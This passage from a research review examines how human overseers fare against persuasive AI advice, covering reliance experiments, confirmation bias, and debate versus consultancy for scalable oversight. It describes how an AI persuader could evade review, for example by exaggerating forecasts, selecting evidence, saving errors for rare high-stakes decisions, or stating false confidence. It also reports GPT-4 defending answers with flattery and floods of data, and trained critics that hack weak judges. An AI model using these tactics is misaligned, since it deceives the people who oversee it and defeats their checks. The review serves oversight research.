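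An overseer would get some protection from averaging her forecast with the AI's. If she records hers before the conversation, the AI can't talk her out of it. But the AI can still shift the average by exaggerating. Suppose she thinks an access request has a 20 percent chance of being safe, and the AI's honest estimate is 40 percent. The average is 30 percent, but the AI can raise it to 60 percent by claiming 100.

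Weighting advisers by their past accuracy would reduce the influence of an adviser that regularly exaggerates, but not of one that builds trust first, as the liars in deception chess did.

A persuader could also influence a forecast by choosing the evidence rather than arguing. When Tao and colleagues switched the search service that supplied a model's evidence, the model's Brier score changed by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models they tested. Those search results weren't chosen to mislead, and a persuader that chose them deliberately could probably do more damage.

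Many of an overseer's decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely harm is if an AI agent gets access to a server. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because, if the overseer refuses access, nobody finds out whether the agent would have caused harm. A false forecast may therefore never count against the persuader who made it.

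## Experiments on people deciding with AI advice

An overseer can average her forecast with an AI's, but when she faces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve an access request, she usually reads the AI's advice and then decides. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people who decide this way, with tasks that range from reading X-rays to spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI's errors in these experiments are generally accidental, so the results probably overstate how well people would do against a persuader.

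### What the experiments show on average

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

The tasks used different scores, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference into Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23).

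On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination averages 2.3 points less than the better party. If scores follow a bell curve, the combination would outscore the better party about 44 percent of the time. The gain over people alone is larger. On the same assumption, a person with AI would outscore a person without it about 67 percent of the time.

These averages combine two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and people with the AI 69 percent. On bird photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the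 time, the AI again 73 percent and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that the overall shortfall did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, which left open whether newer AI systems had solved the problem. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers as the 2024 review, suggests that they have not. It covers only experiments with generative AI. AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the results, so the researchers can update it as new work appears.

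The run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those the combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). An effect of that size corresponds to the combination coming out ahead in about 40 percent of comparisons. The shortfall remains but has not clearly grown, since the interval overlaps with the 2024 one.

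Both estimates average over very different experiments, and neither predicts much about a particular workplace. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind current ones. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

### Accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured it on 3,957 questions chosen for their relevance to AI oversight. Some asked whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. The researchers recruited 416 online workers and took the most common of three answers to each question.

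In one condition, the workers had no help. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to avoid nudging the workers towards its top answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Those Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
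| Those Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

With Sonnet's help, overall accuracy barely changed, but the workers corrected far fewer of Sonnet's mistakes. By the override formula, replacing Sonnet's answers with the workers' would be worthwhile only if the ratio of corrected errors to spoiled answers exceeded 1.9. The ratio was about 1.5 without help and 1.3 with it, so the help made the workers slightly less useful as a check on Sonnet.

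Hiding Sonnet's ranking did not prevent this. On questions about lying models, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another candidate was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. Sonnet may have written better rationales for the answers it ranked higher.

The pattern was similar for detailed plans by AI agents. Without help, the workers recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans, and with the candidate answers they recognised 81.2 percent. They also got better at recognising safe plans, so the help reduced false alarms and increased misses. That is a poor trade for an engineer who guards a server. (Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions without establishing that the help caused the differences.)

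### Rejecting right advice

The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. The AI diagnostic tool alone did better than roughly three quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could consult it did about as well, on average, as those who couldn't.

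The radiologists moved their assessments towards the AI tool's predictions, but gave those predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often using the same information. Suppose 10 percent of patients like this one have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance to 50 percent. The AI analyzes the same X-ray and also estimates 50 percent. Its estimate adds almost no new information, but a radiologist who treats it as a second, independent finding would raise her own estimate to 90 percent.

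Moehring's work suggests that a slightly weaker AI can sometimes help a person more than a stronger one if it relies on information the person doesn't already have. This gives a company another reason to choose a protective tool for its independence from what its users already know, as well as for its accuracy.

Gérard Cachon, who discussed the study with Moehring, adds that reviewers are hard to keep motivated when errors are rare. If 2 percent of an AI's decisions are wrong, an employee who reviews 50 a day will find about one error a day. If 0.02 percent are wrong, she will find one every 100 working days, and paying her enough to keep looking carefully becomes expensive. A persuader that makes very few errors, and saves them for important decisions, would face reviewers who have had little reason to stay alert.

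### Reliance in expert trivia teams

People can do much better than the online workers and radiologists did. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems, which used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on an answer, then saw their two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

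The players' first answers were right 42.6 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.2 percent of the time. The final answers were right 81.4 percent of the time, so the teams had synergy by a wide margin. They also beat the 77.5 percent that someone with no knowledge of their own would have scored by always knowing which AI teammate to believe.

Gor and colleagues report that players gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer 1.5 percent of the time, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer when their own was wrong 3.7 percent of the time. Both rates were much higher for some combinations of AI answers. When one AI teammate repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the players failed to adopt the correct answer about 60 percent of the time. When both AI teammates agreed on a wrong answer, the players abandoned a correct one more than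 10 percent of the time. An overseer whose protective tool shares the persuader's errors would often face two AIs that agree on a wrong answer.

Several conditions favoured these teams. The players were experts, and the question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI systems had different weaknesses. The players could also follow each AI's record during the tournament. When their two AI teammates disagreed, the players' success at choosing the right one rose from 27 percent to 88 percent over the rounds.

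On a different kind of question, AI teammates could answer without asking the players, and the teams were slower to act on what they learned. A wrong answer lost the team points, and players could prevent this by muting an AI. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73 percent of the muting decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost the team points. An overseer who waits for visible errors before withdrawing an agent's permissions would make the same mistake, possibly with much worse consequences.

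### Explanations that increase trust in wrong answers as well

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people tell right AI advice from wrong. Online workers checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure.

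When the AI's verdict was right, workers who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for workers without help. But when the verdict was wrong, workers given the same help were less accurate than those without it. These effects largely cancelled out, so the full explanation did not reliably improve accuracy overall.

Another group saw only the search results and quotations. These workers were right 79 percent of the time when the fact-checker was right, a smaller gain. They were right 64 percent of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5 percent for workers without help. Of the nine kinds of help, only this one improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. The quotations were guaranteed to be verbatim, but a persuader could still mislead people by choosing which ones to show.

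The trivia tournaments may help explain why full explanations mislead. Gor and colleagues compared features of the AI teammates' explanations with whether the answers were right and whether players chose them. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were among the best signs of a right answer. Players' choices were linked to more superficial features, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. How firmly the explanation rested on evidence was linked to both right answers and players' choices. These are correlations, but a persuader that learned what wins agreement could easily add quotations to a bad argument.

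The two meta-analyses report different results for AI explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect, while *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. That link is compatible with the fact-checking results. If an AI is usually right and an explanation makes people follow it more often, their accuracy rises even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

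### Confirmation bias

If explanations can't be trusted, an overseer might check the AI's answer herself. Recchia and colleagues tested how well this works for non-experts. They paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants said how likely each of two answers was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

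GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions. After their research, the participants were right on 74 percent. A second group, which also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, was right on 73 percent.

Doing their own research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants counted it as support when they found nothing that contradicted an answer. One wrote of a medical question that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be correct. But in an unfamiliar field, a person can easily search for 20 minutes without finding the fact that matters.

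GPT-4's research questions did little to point people towards that fact. For the 12 questions GPT-4 answered wrongly, experts judged only 39 percent of its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The list's length may also have led people to work through it mechanically.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential positive result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed. In the transcripts for one of the two tests, which covered factual knowledge, longer conversations went with worse answers. Participants did best on questions where they didn't consult the model at all, and each further message went with about 7 percent lower odds of a correct answer.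 (Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the length itself need not have done any harm.)

A simpler strategy could explain much of the success on that test. People could answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 60 percent of both those 30 and the other 70. The person gets 30 right from memory and 42 from the model, for a total of 72. That beats the model by 12, even though the person hasn't detected any errors in what it wrote. If the model's accuracy rises to 95 percent, the lead shrinks to 1.5. The strategy produces synergy when the model is weak, but it isn't oversight, and its benefit disappears as the model gets more of the questions the person knows right.

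This strategy doesn't fit the other test in the 2022 study, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. The length of the conversation made no significant difference in that test. People may really have gained something from questioning the model.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from memory. People who chatted freely with a language model were right 69 percent of the time, while the model alone was right 75 percent of the time. Another group, who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, were right 73 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the model. In a longer 2025 version of the paper, they report that reading both sides helped on the questions the model got wrong. Overseers may therefore do better if they consider the case against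 a recommendation before looking for support.

### Questioning an AI about its own answer

Many people check an AI's answer by asking the AI about it. In one study, 72 consultants from Boston Consulting Group challenged GPT-4 in this way while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. The researchers, who included Kate Kellogg of MIT, logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

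Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes three stages in GPT-4's replies. When consultants first asked for clarification or pointed to a problem, GPT-4 typically replied with more statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. Under further pressure, it used a wider mix of tactics, claiming credibility, restating its logic and writing as though it and the consultant were partners. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

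These tactics made the check almost worthless as evidence. Suppose an AI is right 70 percent of the time, and when users challenge it, it defends 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. Its defence should raise a user's confidence only from 70 to 71 percent, however impressive it sounds. When the AI backs down, its original answer was still right 54 percent of the time. A user learns something from a challenge only if the AI reacts differently when it is wrong, and an AI designed to persuade has a strong incentive to react the same way in both cases.

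If GPT-4 gives a figure for a brand's sales growth, checking the company's accounts is more reliable than questioning GPT-4, because its replies can't change the accounts. Asking GPT-4 for the source can still help, because the reply may show the consultant where to look, but the reply doesn't verify the figure.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the study used the GPT-4 of 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was sometimes defending a reasonable view, as a human analyst might. Walsh also focuses on the model's tactics and doesn't report how often consultants gave in to bad advice. Models from 2026 may concede mistakes more readily or defend them more skilfully, but either way a model's defence of its own answer is not independent evidence for that answer.

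### Dividing the cases between people and AI

The most promising designs don't ask a person to review everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the work came closer to synergy than other combinations, though this is a correlation across studies. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance.

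Jain and colleagues split fact-checking between an AI and people according to the AI's confidence. They ran the AI 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. If more than 62 percent agreed, they used the AI's verdict. People rated the remaining 280 sentences, and their majority vote determined the verdict.

| Who rated the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
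|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People who saw the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People who rated all the sentences without help were wrong 19.4 percent of the time, even by majority vote. The AI alone was wrong 12.3 percent of the time. Dividing the sentences between people and the AI cut the error rate to 10.7 percent, and also showing people the search results and quotations cut it to 8.7 percent. People improved the result despite being less accurate overall because they did better on the sentences that were hard for the AI. The true gain may be slightly smaller, since the researchers chose the 62 percent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

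The best kind of help also changed as raters gained practice. By a later round, the accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Dividing the cases still worked, with 90.3 percent accuracy overall, but showing raters the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence now reduced it. A tool that a company tested on new staff could therefore be making its experienced staff less accurate a year later.

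Rishub Jain then worked with two other teams to see whether the approach works outside fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested it on questions about expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions and people on 49.9 percent. Dividing the questions between them by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain so small that the experiment had almost no chance of distinguishing it from luck. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

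Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into parts. GPT-5-mini broke a question into smaller ones, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. On difficult questions, this raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points for long documents and by 10 for facts that required a web search. On deception, it produced no correct answers in any of the three datasets. In one kind of case, the AI under suspicion had been giving gardening advice, and GPT-5-mini produced only questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A model that divides up the work of oversight also determines what the person examines, and here it left out the main question without any intent to deceive.

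In the study by Shi and colleagues, people and AI were about equally accurate, which left more to gain from combining their answers. People without help were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. People's errors also overlapped less with either model's errors than Sonnet's did with Gemini's, so a human opinion had more potential to correct a model's errors than a second model did.

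Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, and no rule they tried captured much of this potential. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after the fact, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party alone.

Dividing cases by confidence is especially weak against an AI persuader, which can state high confidence or give the same wrong answer every time and so keep its errors away from the people who might catch them. In Xu and colleagues' deception datasets, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, even though it was judging the deception rather than taking part in it.

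A company could also have people review a random sample of the confident cases, but a small sample offers limited protection. Suppose a persuader gives 10 confident wrong answers, and people review a random 5 percent of confident cases and recognise 60 percent of the errors they see. They would have about a 26 percent chance of catching at least one of the ten.

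## Experiments in which AIs argue before human judges

Consultancy experiments are closer to persuasion than most tests of AI advice, because researchers tell the AI to argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Debate adds an opponent as able as the first AI. Comparing the results of debate and consultancy gives a rough idea of how much people could gain from a very good protective tool that matches the persuader's ability and can answer every point it makes.

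Most of the researchers had another purpose. They wanted to know whether debate could give developers reliable human judgments for training AI systems.

### What happens in a session

Carro and colleagues, who also ran the AI juries described earlier, collected 507 judgments from people across five experiments. Each participant saw two statements about an unfamiliar topic in science or technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable.

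The participant picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, one for each statement. Each wrote three turns of up to 100 words, simultaneously, so neither could see the other's current turn. The copy with the true statement cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976. The other copy argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After reading the debate, the participant again picked a statement and rated their confidence.

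In the consultancy version, one copy argued for one of the statements, and the participant could question that copy between turns. The researchers told participants in both versions not to look anything up. A search for Concorde could have quickly settled the supersonic question.

### What an opponent adds

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 judges in the US, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters, and had scientific sources to cite. Judges could question either debater, and a session took about 11 minutes.

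The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent in 448 consultancy sessions. The small average change in consultancy was the net result of large movements in both directions.

| Consultant argued for | Judge began | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The right answer | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
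| The wrong answer | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The experiment in the third row comes closest in this literature to directly measuring how unprotected overseers fare against an AI persuader. The judges knew or had guessed the right answer, and a few minutes with a 2024 model persuaded half of them to abandon it.

The combined rows show that judges' accuracy depended heavily on which answer the consultant argued for. Accuracy rose from 62 percent to 84 percent when the consultant argued for the right answer, and fell from 61 percent to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one, which means judges chose the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. In debate, the side arguing for the wrong answer won only 30 percent of the time. That is a large improvement in resistance, but a persuader that wins 30 percent of the time is still dangerous if the decision is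 about access to a server.

The opponent also does harm when the adviser is right, because it then argues for something false. Judges who heard only a consultant arguing for the right answer were 84 percent accurate, 14 percentage points more accurate than judges of a debate. If these rates held elsewhere, a person whose adviser was right more than about 70 percent of the time would make fewer mistakes, on average, without the opponent. Most commercial AI systems are probably right more often than that on everyday questions. The case for an opponent is therefore strongest where accepting bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice, or where there is a particular reason to suspect the adviser.

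Nearly all the clear benefit of debate went to judges with mainstream views. When they began with the right answer, only about 40 percent kept it after hearing a consultant argue for the wrong one, compared with about 87 percent in debate. Sceptical judges reached 69.0 percent accuracy with debate and 64.3 percent with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. They were better than mainstream judges at resisting consultants who argued for the wrong answer, perhaps because people who distrust official sources are also slow to trust a single chatbot.

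Debate also kept the judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after talking to a single consultant.

### How good is 57.6 percent?

Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model than GPT-4o, and their judges ended up less accurate. Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

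Of the 92 people, 53 (57.6 percent) were right, when coin flips would have got about 46 right. On its own, this result could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 47 to 67 percent. The nine-point lead over consultancy is also small enough to be chance.

The individual changes of mind are better evidence that the debates helped. After debate, 19 people switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who began right switched away from it. About half of those 38 would have switched away if they had been guessing. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who began right switched away. The opponent prevented most of the switches away from the right answer, and people who began wrong were corrected at similar rates in both conditions (35 percent with debate and 41 percent with consultancy).

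So the final score was low partly because fewer than half the judges began with the right answer. If half had, and the same switching rates had applied, about 62 percent would have finished with the right answer. That would still be a weak check on a capable AI because, by the override formula, replacing an AI's answers with verdicts that are right 62 percent of the time helps only if the AI is right less often than that.

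The researchers also asked AI models the questions directly, before any debate. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were each right about 85 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash about 93 percent. A company that only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask a second model than to have people judge a debate. However, the models' training data probably contained these facts, and it would not contain the answer to a question such as whether this week's access request from a particular software agent is safe.

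Reading the debates did not reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent (which could be chance), and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the debaters are stronger than the judge, but not so strong that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. That account is hard to apply to the human judges, who improved even though the gap between them and Claude Opus 4.5 was presumably the largest.

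Judges' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Of the verdicts people gave alone or before a group discussion, 61 percent were right, compared with 75 percent of those given with confidence of at least 85. Only 28 percent of verdicts were that confident. An overseer who had heard both sides could act on her confident verdicts and send the rest for an audit. After a consultancy, where she hears one side, high confidence may only mean that the consultant was persuasive.

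### Voting and discussion among judges

The best human result came from combining votes. Carro and colleagues put 216 people into groups of three who had read debates on the same question, and took the majority vote as each group's answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent to 65.3 percent.

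The researchers formed the 72 groups on paper after collecting the data. Weighted voting was right in only two more groups than simple voting. The gain over individual judges is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts, since three independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 65 percent of the time.

In another condition, two to four participants discussed the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before and 62.2 percent after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54 to 57 percent, which could easily be chance. A company that wants several people to review an AI's recommendation should probably collect their votes before they speak to each other.

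### Why earlier judges did better

Debate's good reputation comes mostly from experiments in which judges were right far more often with debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline. The debaters were people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. They had read a science fiction story and argued about a hard comprehension question. The judge had not read the story and could see only short quotations that the debaters chose, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when they had heard enough.

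Judges were right in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates took fewer rounds. Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at this in 2023. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one, apparently because its lies were easy to catch. When GPT-4 argued both sides of a debate, judges were no more accurate than when it acted as a consultant.

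A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with stronger AI debaters. This time, human judges were more accurate when two AIs debated than when a single AI argued for one answer. The table compares the results for human judges.

| Experiment | Who argued | What only the debaters had | Consultancy | Debate |
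|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | The story | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Scientific sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | No special source | 49% | 58% |

Debate leads by about ten points in every row except the GPT-4 row. The overall level falls as the debaters' private evidence becomes less important, but the models also get stronger down the table, and the judges and questions differ.

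Khan and colleagues also tested how a judge's accuracy changes as the AIs arguing before it become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. But when both debaters became more persuasive, the judge became more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more than the side with the wrong one. The judge in these tests was GPT-4 Turbo, so the trend has yet to be shown with human judges.

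These results are hard to interpret because the judges couldn't read the story. Any genuine quotation tells such a judge a lot, so debate may have helped simply by showing the judge more of the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because half of all consultants argue for something false. Judges also did better with debate than unaided when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but otherwise debate gave little or no advantage over answering unaided.

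Yet debate doesn't always work well when the text is hidden from judges. Liu and colleagues had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories they hadn't read. The judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Each order was used equally often, so they averaged about 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The researchers had the other side accuse the most plausible innocent suspect, and most of the debates included rhetorical tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge. The human judges couldn't ask questions.

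The successful story experiments therefore had other advantages besides hiding the text from judges. They gave judges quotations that neither debater could fake, as well as training or feedback. Carro and colleagues' judges had none of these, and a debater could tell them that working supersonic airliners didn't exist.

### When the judge can see everything

Two 2026 papers by the same three researchers examine when debate helps without any hidden text. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one AI solves a programming or logic problem and a second AI, the critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker AI judge, which can see the whole problem, then decides whether the solution is right. The critic can agree, so neither AI has to defend an answer it judges to be false.

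Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the judge's score rose by 14 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Judges in those pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more right ones.

In each successful pairing, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the failures, the judge did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a company could test both conditions before giving a tool to its staff. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later report, adds mathematics problems and finds that the judge also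 needs a minimum level of ability.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same is true of human judges, an overseer could get most of the value of a debate by reading one good objection, which takes much less time. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Training AIs by debate

The debaters in these experiments were mostly ordinary models instructed to debate. The original proposal, however, was to train AIs on debates by rewarding whichever side wins. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that such training can make judges more accurate.

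Google DeepMind, whose work on reward hacking in mathematics is discussed above, also trained a model against a critic that attacked its solutions. The weaker AI judge stayed reliable for much longer with the critic than without it. Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic, 74.7 percent with it, and 77.3 percent with training on the true answers.

That success depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. The problem seems closely related to the throughput advantage of AI persuaders over people, and the remedy is similar to slowing the persuader down.

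In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that their solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer version of the game, the critic sometimes called a solution correct at first and then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

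A protective tool that a company trained to win users over could pick up the same habit and warn about everything. Rewarding the tool for being right would avoid this, but requires knowing the right answers. More rounds of debate may offer some protection. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues (2026) found that longer debates were harder to win by exploiting the judge, and that optimising the critic as well as the solver added little. All the 2026 training experiments used AI judges, so it is unknown what a critic would learn from thousands of debates before human judges.

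### How far the results carry over to real oversight

The even split between right and wrong consultants is unrealistic, and it probably makes people look more resistant than they are. People will trust a real adviser that has been right for months more than a consultant in an 11-minute session. Real advisers also choose their own answers. When *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* let the consultant choose, the AI judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, they were slightly less likely to accept a correct choice and much less likely to accept a wrong one.

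Carro and colleagues also limited each debater to 300 words for the whole debate, about the length of a single message from an unrestricted AI persuader in the contests with expert humans. This limit removes much of what makes AI persuaders effective, but it also leaves the honest side little room to explain a subtle error, so longer debates could turn out better or worse. An employer could impose the same limit on its own AI adviser, but not on an outside AI that emails staff.

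Practised judges would probably do better than most of these participants. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, each judge in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time, and the top two got all 36 of their debates right. The judges learned the correct answer after every session, whereas an engineer approving access requests seldom finds out. Some common mistakes also look easy to fix. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, for example, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

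Liu and colleagues' results suggest that judges could also be taught to look for physical evidence. Judges who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who relied on things like motive. But the easier cases may have had better physical evidence, so this doesn't show that telling people to look for it would help.

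The assumption that the right answer always has a capable advocate is the one most likely to fail outside the laboratory. Researchers know the answer and can tell a model to defend it. A manager choosing between Lind and Okafor can tell a second AI to argue for Okafor, but if neither candidate is suitable, both AIs will be arguing for the wrong choice. Even when the opposing AI is on the right side, it may share the persuader's blind spots and miss the argument that would win. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters who had read the whole story, and even then the honest side failed to use important evidence in 46 percent of the debates that the judge got wrong.

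## Direct tests of tools that protect people during a conversation

In a debate, the second AI argues for the opposite answer whether or not that answer is right, whereas a warden warns the user only when something looks wrong. In 2026, several research groups tested tools like the warden on people while they talked to a persuasive AI. Other groups tested a much simpler tool, a short written warning before the conversation starts.

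### A warden against an adviser with a hidden goal

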